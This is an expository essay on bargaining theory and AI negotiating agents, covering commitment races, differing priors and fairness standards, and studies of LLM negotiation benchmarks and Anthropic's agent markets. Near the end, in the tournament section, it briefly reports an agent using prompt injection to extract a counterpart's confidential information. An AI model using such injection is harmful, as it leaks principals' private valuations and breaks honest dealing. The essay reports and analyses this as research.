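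- A high-value buyer could refuse for a moment until an uninformed seller dropped to 4. It would gain 6 half the time, or 3 on average.

These can't all be true, because the uninformed seller and the high-value buyer are both counting on the same 6. With these beliefs, the valuation is 10 in three quarters of cases, so the average surplus is 8.5. The sellers' claims alone take all of it, and the buyer's adds another 2.25. There must therefore be enough delay to make pretending costly. In the equilibrium that Feinberg and Skrzypacz construct, the informed seller's price climbs towards 10 as the buyer refuses, and the uninformed seller copies it for a while before giving up and asking 4.

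The result applies to equilibria that meet certain restrictions on what the parties infer from each other's moves. It also requires that the seller might be completely certain. If the best-informed seller is only 99% sure, the delay vanishes as offers become more frequent, because any doubt eventually leads the seller to lower its price to 4, which the buyer can wait for. Delay could arise when the instructions of a buyer's agent may have leaked to the seller.

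### Not knowing whether the other side will yield

Even parties who know each other's valuations can be unsure what the other will do. Friedenberg (2019), in *Supplement to "Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty"*, observes that parties in some long relationships can learn each other's preferences, so hidden information is a poor explanation when their negotiations fail.

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) suppose that each party has a small chance of being stubborn, demanding a fixed share and never accepting less. A flexible party then has a reason to pretend to be stubborn. If it offers any compromise, the other side learns that it is flexible and holds out, and the flexible party concedes almost immediately. When offers are frequent, bargaining becomes a war of attrition in which each side waits for the other to give in completely.

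In the running case, suppose the seller's valuation is 0.4, the buyer's is 0.6, and each knows the other's. The seller insists on a price of 0.54 and the buyer on 0.46, so each demands 70% of the 0.2 surplus. Each is stubborn with probability 5%, and each day of delay reduces the gains from a deal by 10%.

A flexible party that concedes now gains 0.06. It loses a tenth of that, or 0.006, by waiting another day. If the other side concedes instead, the flexible party gains 0.14, which is 0.08 more. Waiting therefore breaks even if the other side concedes at a rate of 0.006/0.08 = 7.5% a day. In equilibrium each side concedes at this rate, because if one conceded faster, the other would never give in, and if it conceded more slowly, the other would give in at once.

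Only flexible parties concede, so each day without a concession makes it more likely that a party who is still holding out is stubborn. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin, 2006), a set of lecture notes on the model, gives a formula for the date when the last flexible party concedes, which is day 40 in this example. Two stubborn parties meet in one of every 400 cases, and they never agree.

A flexible party is willing to concede at the start, so it expects no more than the 0.06 it would get by conceding. Two flexible parties therefore expect 0.12 between them and lose 40% of the surplus. If delay reduced their payoffs half as fast, they would wait twice as long and lose the same share. The loss also doesn't depend on who makes offers when, as long as both sides can make them frequently.

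The loss stays at 40% in this example even if only one party in a million is stubborn, because the two sides are evenly matched. If the buyer demands 60% and the seller still demands 70%, the seller is weaker. It would get 40% of the surplus by conceding, while the buyer would get only 30%, so the seller loses more from each day of waiting. By Levin's formula, the seller concedes immediately with probability 53% if one party in 20 is stubborn, and 97% if one in a million is. Abreu and Gul prove that delay disappears as stubbornness becomes rare. If there are also many different stubborn demands to imitate, equally patient parties split the surplus about evenly.

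In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023) ran the model in the laboratory and found that subjects imitated the stubborn bargainers the experimenters had built into the game.

Stubbornness need not be rare or irrational among software agents, since a principal can write a fixed demand into its agent's instructions. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, warns of "commitment races", in which AI systems or their overseers hurry to commit to demands and threats before the other side does. They are like two drivers heading for each other who each want to be seen throwing out the steering wheel first, and who crash if both do it.

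### Priors that come from training

Training shapes what an AI agent expects of its counterparts, and two developers may produce agents with different expectations without either choosing those expectations. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) uses the example of a threat.

Suppose one agent demands 20 from another and threatens to do 100 of damage if the target refuses, though carrying out the threat would also hurt the threatening agent. Only some agents can bind themselves to carry out such a threat, so the target should pay if it thinks the chance that the threat is real is above 20%. The threatening agent can bind itself, and does so because it thinks the target puts that chance at 50%. The target puts it at 10% and refuses, so the threat is carried out and both are hurt. This couldn't happen if they had a common prior that both knew, because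 the agent would make the threat only if the chance was above 20%, and then the target would pay.

Clifton suggests that, when the stakes are high, developers could agree in advance on how their agents will form a shared estimate from public data. Averaging the agents' reports wouldn't work, because the target of a threat would gain by understating its belief that the threat is real.

Clifton, in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, shows why agents may be unable to correct their priors by watching each other, however much data they have. In the example, a responder can accept or reject a share of a fixed sum, and observers have seen it reject every offer below 0.2. It might be willing to give up 0.15 because it dislikes unfairness and another 0.05 to protect its reputation, or 0.05 because of unfairness and 0.15 for reputation. Both explanations fit every past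 game equally well.

The two explanations predict different behavior only when a reputation has no future value. A responder motivated mostly by a dislike of unfairness then accepts anything above 0.15, while one that was mostly protecting its reputation accepts anything above 0.05. So a proposer that started out 90% sure of the reputation explanation is still 90% sure after a million earlier games. It expects 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 from offering just over 0.05, and 0.85 from offering just over 0.15, so it makes the lower offer. If the responder dislikes unfairness, it rejects that offer and both get nothing.

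### Two ideas of a fair deal

Agents can also agree on all the facts and still fail to reach a deal because they have different standards of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game that has two good outcomes. One gives the players 4 and 1, the other gives them 2 each, and if they aim for different outcomes they get nothing. An agent that maximises the total picks the first, while an agent that favours the worse-off player picks the second. Tossing a coin between the two outcomes can also be justified, since it maximises the product of the players' average gains.

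Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the pairs typically cooperated. In games like the one above, pairs trained on the same standard of fairness did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs trained on different standards did much worse.

They then gave each agent a list of acceptable standards and let it switch when the other side seemed to be following a different one. In the simple game, coordination failed only when the two lists had no standard in common. But an agent that accepts several standards ends up following the preferred standard of an agent that accepts only one, so the flexibility that prevents breakdowns also makes an agent easier to exploit.

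These agents knew each other's payoffs, which makes the problem easier than ordinary bargaining. If a seller values the good at 0.4, a buyer values it at 0.6, and both believe the gains should be split equally, they should trade at 0.5, but neither can work that out without knowing the other's valuation. Each could also misreport its own valuation and claim that the resulting price is fair.

### Would copies of one model agree?

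If most agents come from a few widely used models, they may share priors and standards of fairness. Two copies that read the same case file should estimate the same chance that the first firm wins. Whatever that chance is, both would then accept any settlement within a range 20 wide.

The parties may not need to be copies if they both trust the same forecaster. Clifton's research agenda describes two countries that let a war simulator decide who gets a territory, to avoid the cost of fighting. The two firms could do the same with a simulated trial. If both think the simulator is accurate, each expects to win 70% of the time without paying the trial cost of 10, so both should accept even though they disagree about the odds. Agreeing on a simulator might be harder, particularly if one side's supplier built it.

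Even when agents are copies with the same training, each copy's instructions remain private. Developers may also train their agents separately, and Stastny and colleagues found in experiments that there was some loss even between separately trained agents with the same standard of fairness.

Similarity between agents can make a war of attrition worse. If two copies are equally patient and make the same demand, neither gives in at the start, as in the case that lost 40%. And if everyone else's agent is known to be accommodating, a principal gains by telling its own agent to hold out for 70%.

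## How much do people and language models lose in practice?

When a negotiation fails, outsiders rarely learn whether a deal could have benefited both sides. To measure the loss, researchers need to know what the item was worth to each side. In a laboratory they can assign those values, but in a real market they have to infer them from what people bid, accept and refuse.

### Used-car dealers

Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied bargaining in the American wholesale used-car trade, which handles about 15 million cars a year. Each car first goes to auction with a secret minimum price. If the highest bid falls short of the minimum, as happens more than two thirds of the time, the auction house carries offers between the seller and the highest bidder by telephone until they agree or one of them gives up. Larsen analysed about 265,000 of these negotiations, including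 those that failed.

The auction prices show how much the cars are worth to buyers. Sellers' values are harder to infer. A seller that accepts $6,000 must value the car at $6,000 or less, and one that walks away from $6,000 must value it at $6,000 or more. Larsen counted how often sellers did each. These counts limit the possible distributions of sellers' values without assuming any theory of how the two sides bargain, so the results are ranges.

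About 35% of the negotiations failed. In 17–24% of all negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did but they still didn't trade, so roughly half or more of the failures were wasteful. The parties lost 12–23% of the available surplus. *The losses from failed negotiations* (Larsen, 2019) puts this loss at several hundred dollars to more than $1,000 per car, for cars that usually sell for $6,000 to $10,000.

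Very little of this loss was unavoidable in the sense of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. For cars sold by dealers, the second-best would come within $9–59 of full efficiency, which is less than 3% of the surplus. Actual bargaining fell short of the second-best by $377–1,123. The second-best captures a much larger share of the surplus here than the 84.4% in the uniform case because most sellers value their cars far less than the buyers do. The worthwhile deals it would still miss are mainly those in which the two values are close together, so little surplus would be lost.

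Larsen considers several explanations for the rest of the loss. The dealers may be playing one of haggling's many inefficient equilibria. Haggling may also be a poor procedure however well people play it. Or the comparison may be unfair, because the second-best rule requires everyone to know the spread of values. One estimate supports the second explanation. If the seller could make a single final offer and stick to it, the two sides would together gain $2,344–4,999 per negotiation on average, compared with $1,993–3,933 from the actual procedure.

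The auction also helps, because it selects the highest bidder before bargaining starts. When Larsen simulated bargaining with a randomly chosen buyer, the loss rose to 39–45% of the surplus. Two software agents that meet without an auction may be closer to that case.

### Strangers on eBay

Most eBay buyers, unlike used-car dealers, don't bargain for a living, and they seem to miss more deals. The site's Best Offer feature lets a buyer answer a listed price with a lower one, after which either side can make counteroffers. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) covers 88 million such listings, more than 25 million of which led to back-and-forth bargaining. A third of these negotiations ended in immediate agreement, the outcome that models with full information predict, but most ended in a delayed agreement or no deal.

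*How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2025) used 12,012 negotiations over 36 products to estimate how many of the failures were wasteful. For the median product, at least 37% of the pairs with a surplus failed to trade, and this lower bound ranged from 18% to 54% across products. For one popular phone, the buyer valued the phone more than the seller did in at least 50.8% of negotiations, but only 27.6% ended in a trade, so the parties missed at least 46% of the worthwhile deals. The share of surplus they lost was probably smaller, since deals with little surplus are the easiest to miss.

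Freyberger and Larsen found that experience didn't seem to reduce missed deals. If anything, there were more when the buyer had more experience or the seller had more reviews. Yet according to Bergemann and colleagues, earlier work on eBay shows that experienced players capture more of the surplus. With practice, people may learn to get a better price but not to miss fewer deals. Fewer deals failed when the seller had given eBay secret limits for automatically accepting or declining offers, a simple way of delegating to a program. But sellers chose whether to use this feature, so other differences between them could explain the result.

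### Free talk

On 23 May 2016, eBay's German site began letting desktop users, but not phone users, attach a message to an offer. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) compared the two groups in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* and found that messages reduced the rate of failed bargains by 14% among those who sent them. People started writing messages at once, but the benefit took longer to appear.

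Kathleen Valley and colleagues ran laboratory double auctions in which people could talk before naming their prices. Larsen reports that their 2002 study found that communication can let people do better than the second-best.

In theory, talk alone can't explain how people beat the second-best, because it is the limit for any equilibrium, with or without conversation. People who beat it must not have been maximizing their own earnings given what the other side was doing. Larsen cites an argument by Bazerman and colleagues that negotiators may care about each other's gains or be bad at pretending to have a different valuation. A buyer who values the item at 0.9 may find it hard to talk like one who values it at 0.6. If so, the seller can believe more of what the buyer says, and the two can make deals that more skilful liars would miss.

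### Fifteen thousand negotiations between models

Bergemann and colleagues tested five language models that were current in 2025 but have since been overtaken: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played as buyer and as seller against all five, including itself. All 25 pairings bargained over the same 600 product listings, 400 with a surplus and 200 without, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The seller posted a price, the buyer replied, and they had up to ten rounds to agree.

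The models' instructions included advice from experts on opening offers and concessions, a rule against ever accepting a loss, and a requirement to calculate their gain before committing. The models could also look up the item's past price range.

Their results in cases with a surplus are below, averaged over all five opponents. The surplus shares cover only negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Deals closed as buyer | Deals closed as seller | Surplus share as buyer | Surplus share as seller |
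|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98% | 96% | 47% | 77% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 97% | 92% | 45% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 95% | 34% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 92% | 35% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 95% | 24% | 58% |

Overall, the models closed about 94% of the worthwhile deals. o3 got the best prices and closed the most deals, despite the usual tradeoff between price and the risk of no deal. As a seller, it opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then made larger concessions than any other seller. Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and gave up after the fewest rounds. It got the worst prices and closed the fewest deals.

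The study tested only five models, too few to separate the effect of a high opening price from everything else that makes o3 a better negotiator. The results also depend on the opponents. When o3 was the seller, it took 88% of the surplus from Gemini-2.5-Flash but only 68% from a copy of itself. There was no penalty for waiting within the ten rounds, so a buyer facing a high but falling price had good reason to hold out until near the end. Most negotiations finished after about six or seven rounds.

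A stronger buyer can pressure a weaker agent into selling at a loss, as the 200 listings without a surplus show. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 9.5%. Averaged over all five buyers, their rates were 2.3% and 1.9%, exactly a fifth as high, so neither model sold at a loss to any of the other four. In a test without o3, neither would have sold at a loss on these listings, so a principal can't assume that an agent that has always respected its limit will do so against a stronger opponent.

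### Training for price and training for agreement

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small open models, the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. They first trained the models to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the models bargained against GPT-4.1 and received a reward after each negotiation.

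Imitation raised the models' share of the surplus by 15–40 percentage points, but in most cases they closed fewer deals. When selling to GPT-4.1, the larger model closed 97% of worthwhile deals before imitation and 49% afterwards. Reinforcement learning reversed both changes. The larger model's deal rate as a seller rose to 99%, and its surplus share fell back to 40%, almost exactly where it had started.

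Tougher bargaining didn't always help even the tougher side. Before training, the larger model as a seller captured about 38% of the available surplus against GPT-4.1, counting failed deals as zero. After imitation, it captured at most 68% of the surplus in completed deals in any price range, but half the deals were lost, so it captured no more than 34% overall. The smaller model benefited more. Its deal rate as a seller fell by only 10 percentage points, while its share rose from 33% to 61%.

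The reward explains much of the reversal. It included the agent's share of the surplus from a deal, but counted both no deal and a deal at a loss as zero, so the agent wasn't penalized for closing a bad deal. The smaller model became worse at refusing bad deals. As a seller facing OpenAI's o3-mini, it made false deals in 4% of no-surplus cases before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for deals at a loss.

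### Supply contracts and an equilibrium benchmark

Liang and Xu's game allows a comparison between models and ideal bargainers, which the consumer-goods tests don't, because Feng and colleagues worked out its equilibrium in 2015. A seller makes goods for 30 each, and a buyer resells them for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, but a worthwhile contract exists in either case. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and each round of delay reduces the deal's value to both of them.

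The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba and ranged from older ones such as GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. The results below compare them with the benchmark in 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model.

| | Models | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Deals closed | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Surplus realised, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
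| Surplus realised, counting delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Like the used-car dealers, the models lost far more than private information alone makes unavoidable. Their total loss ranged from 25% to 39%, depending on how patient Liang and Xu told the agents to be, and most of it came from delay.

In these experiments, each round reduced a party's gain by 10% to 60%, far more than a few seconds' delay normally would. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figure as a stress test. If delay doesn't reduce gains, the loss is less than 5%. Most of that loss comes from poor contract terms, about a quarter from failed deals and an eighth from false deals.

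The extra rounds came partly from sellers' opening offers. In the equilibrium, a seller that moves first makes an offer that high-demand buyers accept and low-demand buyers refuse. The models instead opened with about 60 units on average, halfway between the two levels of demand. This is too little for a high-demand buyer and too much for a low-demand one, so the parties needed more offers to find the right quantity. Buyers sometimes pretended to have low demand, as the theory predicts, but they did so least often in the conditions where it should be most common.

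More capable models made better deals but took longer to reach them. When bargaining with their own copies, the three flagship models realised 98.9% of the surplus before discounting and made no false deals, in which one side accepts a loss. The three weakest models made such deals in 19.2% of negotiations, and GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36.2%. Qwen3-Max, which took 3.75 rounds on average, realised 98.7% of the surplus before discounting but only 50.8% after it, the lowest discounted share of any model.

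Conversation helped the models slightly, as it helped people on eBay. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the share of deals closed fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of surplus realised before discounting fell from 95.4% to 92.8%.

### People, language models and a calculating program

Unlike these studies, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave the same task to 216 people, two language models from 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and a purpose-built program.

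Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as four blue chips for three green ones, and either of the others could accept. The game ended after nine proposals, and the people could receive their gains in cash. People played only with people, and each kind of program played only with its own kind.

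The program kept a list of the values the other players might have. It proposed the swap with the highest expected gain for itself, then used each acceptance or refusal to rule out values inconsistent with that response. The table shows each group's gains as a share of the most that players could have gained with full information. The ranges cover games with two to four colours.

| Players | Share of the maximum gain | Typical proposal |
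|---|---|---|
| People | 54–60% | Roughly one chip for one |
| GPT-4o | 54–69% | Gives more chips than it asks for |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37–42% | Gives more chips than it asks for |
| Purpose-built program | 74–80% | Asks for more chips than it gives |

GPT-4o realised as much surplus as people did but traded differently. Its copies usually accepted each other's generous proposals. But by trading early, players often used up chips they needed for a better swap later. The program's demanding proposals were often refused, yet it still realised the most surplus.

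One reason may be that the program was demanding only when it made proposals. When it responded to one, it accepted any swap that left it better off, so its copies could infer from a refusal that the swap wouldn't have done so. A player that turned down profitable swaps to make its chips look more valuable would mislead the program, but Qian and colleagues didn't test it against such a player.

### Does a high deal rate mean the problem is solved?

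Models that close 94% or 99% of worthwhile deals seem to do much better than people on eBay, who miss more than a third of them. These results don't show that language models have largely overcome the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite described, because the theoretical limit depends on how the two sides' values are spread, and these tests used different spreads.

The limit is easy to work out for the listings that Bergemann and colleagues took from Craigslist, a classified-ads site. With the item's lowest reference price set to 1, the seller's cost was equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, and the buyer's valuation anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1. By the same method as in the uniform case, the virtual valuation is 2v − 2.1 and the virtual cost is 2c − 0.6. A mechanism can pay for itself only if the gap between valuation and cost averages at least 0.75 across the deals it completes.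 The average over all worthwhile deals is 0.68, so the second-best rule only has to leave out deals with a gap below about 0.14.

| Values and rule | Worthwhile deals closed | Surplus realised |
|---|---|---|
| Both values from 0 to 1, second-best | 56% | 84% |
| Craigslist ranges, second-best | 89% | 99% |
| Craigslist ranges, fixed price of 0.9 | 89% | 98% |

A fixed price of 0.9, with no bargaining, would realise 98% of the surplus on these items. High efficiency in this benchmark is therefore compatible with the theorem and gives little evidence of how the same models would perform when the two sides' values overlap more. However, the maximum achievable efficiency was also high in the used-car market, and experienced dealers still fell well short of it.

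The table also shows why a deal rate is a poor measure of surplus. The fixed price misses 11% of the worthwhile deals but less than 2% of the surplus, because the deals it misses are small. As a buyer, Gemini-2.5-Flash may have lost less surplus than its deal rate suggests, since it closed 90% of worthwhile deals when its valuation was in the top fifth and only 80% when it was in the second-lowest fifth. Qwen3-Max lost more than its deal rate suggests because it closed its deals so late.

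With the ranges in the second row, an incentive compatible, individually rational and budget balanced mechanism can close at most 89% of worthwhile deals, because deals with small gaps are the hardest to pay for. The five models closed about 94%. The comparison is rough, since the 94% also covers Amazon products with other price ranges and nobody told the agents how the experimenters had drawn the values. Still, it suggests that the models closed deals that well-informed, purely self-interested bargainers would have missed.

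Agreeableness could explain this. A buyer that accepts the first acceptable price is more likely to get a deal but pays more for it. It still has private information but doesn't use it to its own advantage. The training experiment supports this explanation, because the same 14-billion-parameter model, facing the same opponent, went from missing 3% of worthwhile deals to missing half after it learned to hold out for better prices. But it held out too much and ended up with less than before. An agent that maximised its principal's gain would have given way more often, so the loss between two such agents is probably smaller than this result suggests.

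Agreeableness alone doesn't explain the high deal rate. If it did, Gemini-2.5-Flash would have done best as a buyer and o3 worst. Gemini-2.5-Flash made large concessions but often quit too early, while o3 kept talking and gave ground when it had to. Some of the high deal rate must come from this kind of skill, but the benchmark can't show how much, because a skilful agent's deal rate also depends on whether its opponents hold out.

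The same tension appeared in 2017, when Mike Lewis and colleagues trained small neural networks to divide a set of objects by negotiating in English. Networks that only imitated human dialogues compromised too readily. When the researchers trained them to maximise their own score, they bargained harder, and their negotiations with people ended without a deal more often.

In that study, imitation produced soft bargainers and reward produced tough ones, the reverse of what happened with Qwen3. The 2017 networks imitated ordinary people, while Qwen3 imitated a model instructed to open aggressively. Reward training then taught Qwen3 to close deals with an opponent that was harder to pressure. So neither method inherently makes an agent agreeable. A developer can change how many deals its agents miss by changing the transcripts, the reward or the training partner, even if their principals' valuations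 and private information stay the same.

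## What changes when an agent bargains for a person?

In most of the tests of language models, the experimenters wrote each agent's valuation into its instructions. A person who sends an agent shopping rarely has such a number to give. The agent has to guess the person's valuation from a short conversation, past purchases or a remark like "nothing too expensive". It then bargains without knowing the other side's valuation and with only an estimate of its principal's.

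### An agent that is right on average

Suppose a seller with a cost of 0.4 offers an item at a fixed price of 0.5, and the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the time, the buyer's agent overestimates the valuation by 0.2, and the other half it underestimates it by 0.2. The agent can't tell which, so its best rule is to buy whenever its estimate is at least 0.5.

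An agent is buying for a person at a price of 0.5, from a seller who values the good at 0.4. If the buyer's valuation is 0.6 but the agent estimates it at 0.4, the agent refuses, and the parties miss a deal worth 0.2. If the buyer's valuation is 0.35 but the agent estimates it at 0.55, the agent buys. The buyer then loses 0.15 and the seller gains 0.1, a net loss of 0.05.

Averaged over all valuations, a buyer would gain 0.125 if the agent made no errors, but gains 0.105 with the errors. Half of the reduction comes from missed deals and half from false ones. The seller loses nothing on average, because there are as many false deals as missed ones, so the agent buys as often as it would without errors.

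The principal's reservation price is their valuation minus their outside option, so an agent that doesn't know about an outside option worth 0.2 will overpay exactly as if it had overestimated the valuation by 0.2.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that each party knows its own valuation. An agent that has only an estimate of its principal's valuation can bargain as if the estimate were correct. The theorem then limits the surplus that two such agents can realise, as measured by their estimates, and errors in those estimates cause their principals a further loss.

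An agent can correct these errors by asking its principal, but not by bargaining more skilfully. If the scale from 0 to 1 stands for $100, a correct answer is worth $2 per purchase on average. The answer can change the decision only when the agent's estimate is within $20 of the price. This happens in 40% of cases, and the answer is then worth $5 on average. The agent should therefore ask when its estimate is that close to the price and the interruption costs its principal less than $5. Anthropic is considering how often its agents should seek human guidance during a negotiation, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays a Financial Times report.

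### Trading books across six offices

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents knew the people they traded for. Employees in six offices each brought in a book they wanted to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. A Claude agent for each employee then promoted their book on a shared trading floor and bargained with the other agents over swaps. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article on a Swedish business news site, reports 201 participants.

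The participants also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic check how well each agent understood its principal's tastes. The typical agent put 61% of the pairs of books in the same order as its principal did. That is about 27 of the 45 pairs, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

It is still a weak basis for trading. Suppose a person's liking for each book and the agent's estimate of it both follow bell curves, and the agent can have whichever book it ranks first. If the agent ranks a share p of all pairs correctly, it captures on average a fraction sin(π(p − ½)) of what the person would gain from getting their true favourite instead of a random book.

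| Pairs in the right order | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 61% | 34% |
| 75% | 71% |
| 90% | 95% |

On these assumptions, an agent that traded perfectly would still lose about two thirds of the possible gain, because it would often be trying to get the wrong book. An agent with perfect knowledge of its principal would have to trade very badly to lose as much. The calculation fits Anthropic's conclusion that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the participants. It also suggests that a somewhat longer interview could help considerably, since raising the share of correct pairs from 61% to 75% would double the gain.

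The finding may not apply to harder bargains. Swapping books leaves less room to hold out than haggling over a price does, and the organisers wanted everyone to be happy with the outcome. Agents that face determined opponents could lose much more through the trading itself.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions, and found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the rest were also told to make sure everyone got a book they liked. Realtid reports that the ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing Haiku, the company's cheapest model, with the more powerful Opus raised the score by about 0.12. Some of that gain may have come from understanding the same five-minute chat better rather than from bargaining better.

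Human brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients. Based on the evidence from the book market, the test of understanding would catch the larger problem.

### Four markets for the same belongings

The agents in Project Deal had more information to work from. Anthropic ran this earlier market in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. Claude interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes, asking what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each participant had a budget of $100, and together they listed over 500 items.

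The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants exchanged real goods for only one run, an all-Opus one, and they didn't know which it was until they had answered a survey about all four.

The stronger model got better prices. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

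A price gap only moves money between principals. If everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, the seller's $2.68 gain and the buyer's $2.45 saving would nearly cancel out, so both would pay for the better model without getting a much better price.

Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users in the mixed markets. This looks more like a gain in efficiency, though some of those deals may have come at the expense of people with Haiku. The real all-Opus market produced 186 of the 782 deals across the four runs, so the three simulated runs averaged more, about 199 each. Better agents don't seem to have increased the total number of deals by much, if at all.

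Participants rated deals by the weaker Haiku agents about as fair as deals by Opus agents (4.06 and 4.05, on a scale where 4 means fair to both parties). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the results of their Opus run higher and 11 ranked those of their Haiku run higher. Anthropic warns that people with worse agents might not realise they are worse off.

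The ranking is weak evidence for that warning, though, because it comes from only 28 people. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer their Opus run for a standard test to reject chance as the explanation. The fairness ratings are more persuasive, and they are easy to explain because someone who gets $38 for a broken bike can't know that another agent would have got $65.

In both experiments, employees of a single AI company traded used belongings or books with each other. Project Deal's participants were volunteers, and one told his agent that it was important to seem nice and not like a haggler. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make that market especially competitive, and that companies would put agents under very different incentives.

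### A tournament of instructions

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with prizes, which give people more reason to win. In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and negotiated with every other agent in three settings: a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. The paper's first version analyses about 120,000 negotiations, and NDTV Profit now gives the total as more than 180,000.

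In the chair sale, the two sides bargained over a price. The lease and the job offer covered several issues, so the agents could also create surplus by conceding on the issues that mattered less to them. The organisers scored each agent on how much value it claimed, how much value the two sides created together, how the other side felt afterwards and how few turns it needed.

Another model rated each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and an interest in the other side's needs. Warm agents reached deals more often, both in negotiations over price and in those over several issues. But they claimed less for themselves in the deals they reached, while dominant agents claimed more. A few lines of instructions thus produced the familiar tradeoff between price and the chance of a deal. In the negotiations over several issues, warm agents earned more points overall because the extra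 deals outweighed the worse terms.

The contest doesn't prove that warmth itself caused these results, because participants chose their own wording, and those who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. It also can't show how a stronger model would have responded to the same instructions.

Some participants used methods with no close human equivalent. NDTV Profit reports that in one negotiation an agent tried to obtain the other side's confidential information by prompt injection, which means writing a message so that the model reading it treats it as an instruction. Vaccaro and colleagues count prompt injection among the tactics whose effectiveness negotiation theory doesn't fully explain.

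An attack that reveals a buyer's valuation to the seller can make a deal more likely and still harm the buyer. A seller that learns the valuation is 0.6 can ask 0.59. A buyer that fears a leak could tell its agent that the limit is 0.5. This protects the true figure, but the agent will refuse every price between 0.5 and 0.6. Some principals may therefore withhold their true valuations from their agents, even though they will miss some deals.

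### Sending an agent that can't give way

A principal may have another reason to set a limit below its true valuation. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. One way to do this is to send a delegate whose instructions are hard to change, provided the other side can see that they are. Another is to send a delegate who has their own reasons to hold out. Economists call this use of delegates strategic delegation.

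Suppose the seller at 0.4 and the buyer at 0.6 know each other's valuations and would otherwise settle at 0.5. The buyer sends an agent that can't pay more than 0.46, and the seller knows this. The seller accepts 0.46 because it still yields a gain of 0.06, and the buyer's gain rises from 0.1 to 0.14. But if the seller has also sent an agent that can't go below 0.54, the two agents can't agree on any price, and the whole surplus of 0.2 is lost.

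With hidden valuations, even one agent that won't change its price wastes surplus. Take the uniform case again, with both valuations between 0 and 1, and suppose two firms each choose one agent for many future deals. A flexible agent adapts to its opponent, and two flexible agents play the straight-line strategies of the double auction. A fixed agent always names its best take-it-or-leave-it price, which is (1 + c)/2 for a seller with valuation c and v/2 for a buyer with valuation v. Each firm can see which kind of agent the other chose.

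| Agents sent | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Share of maximum surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flexible | 0.070 | 0.070 | 84.4% |
| Seller's fixed, buyer's flexible | 0.083 | 0.042 | 75% |
| Seller's flexible, buyer's fixed | 0.042 | 0.083 | 75% |
| Both fixed | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Two fixed agents never trade, because the seller's never asks for less than 0.5 and the buyer's never offers more.

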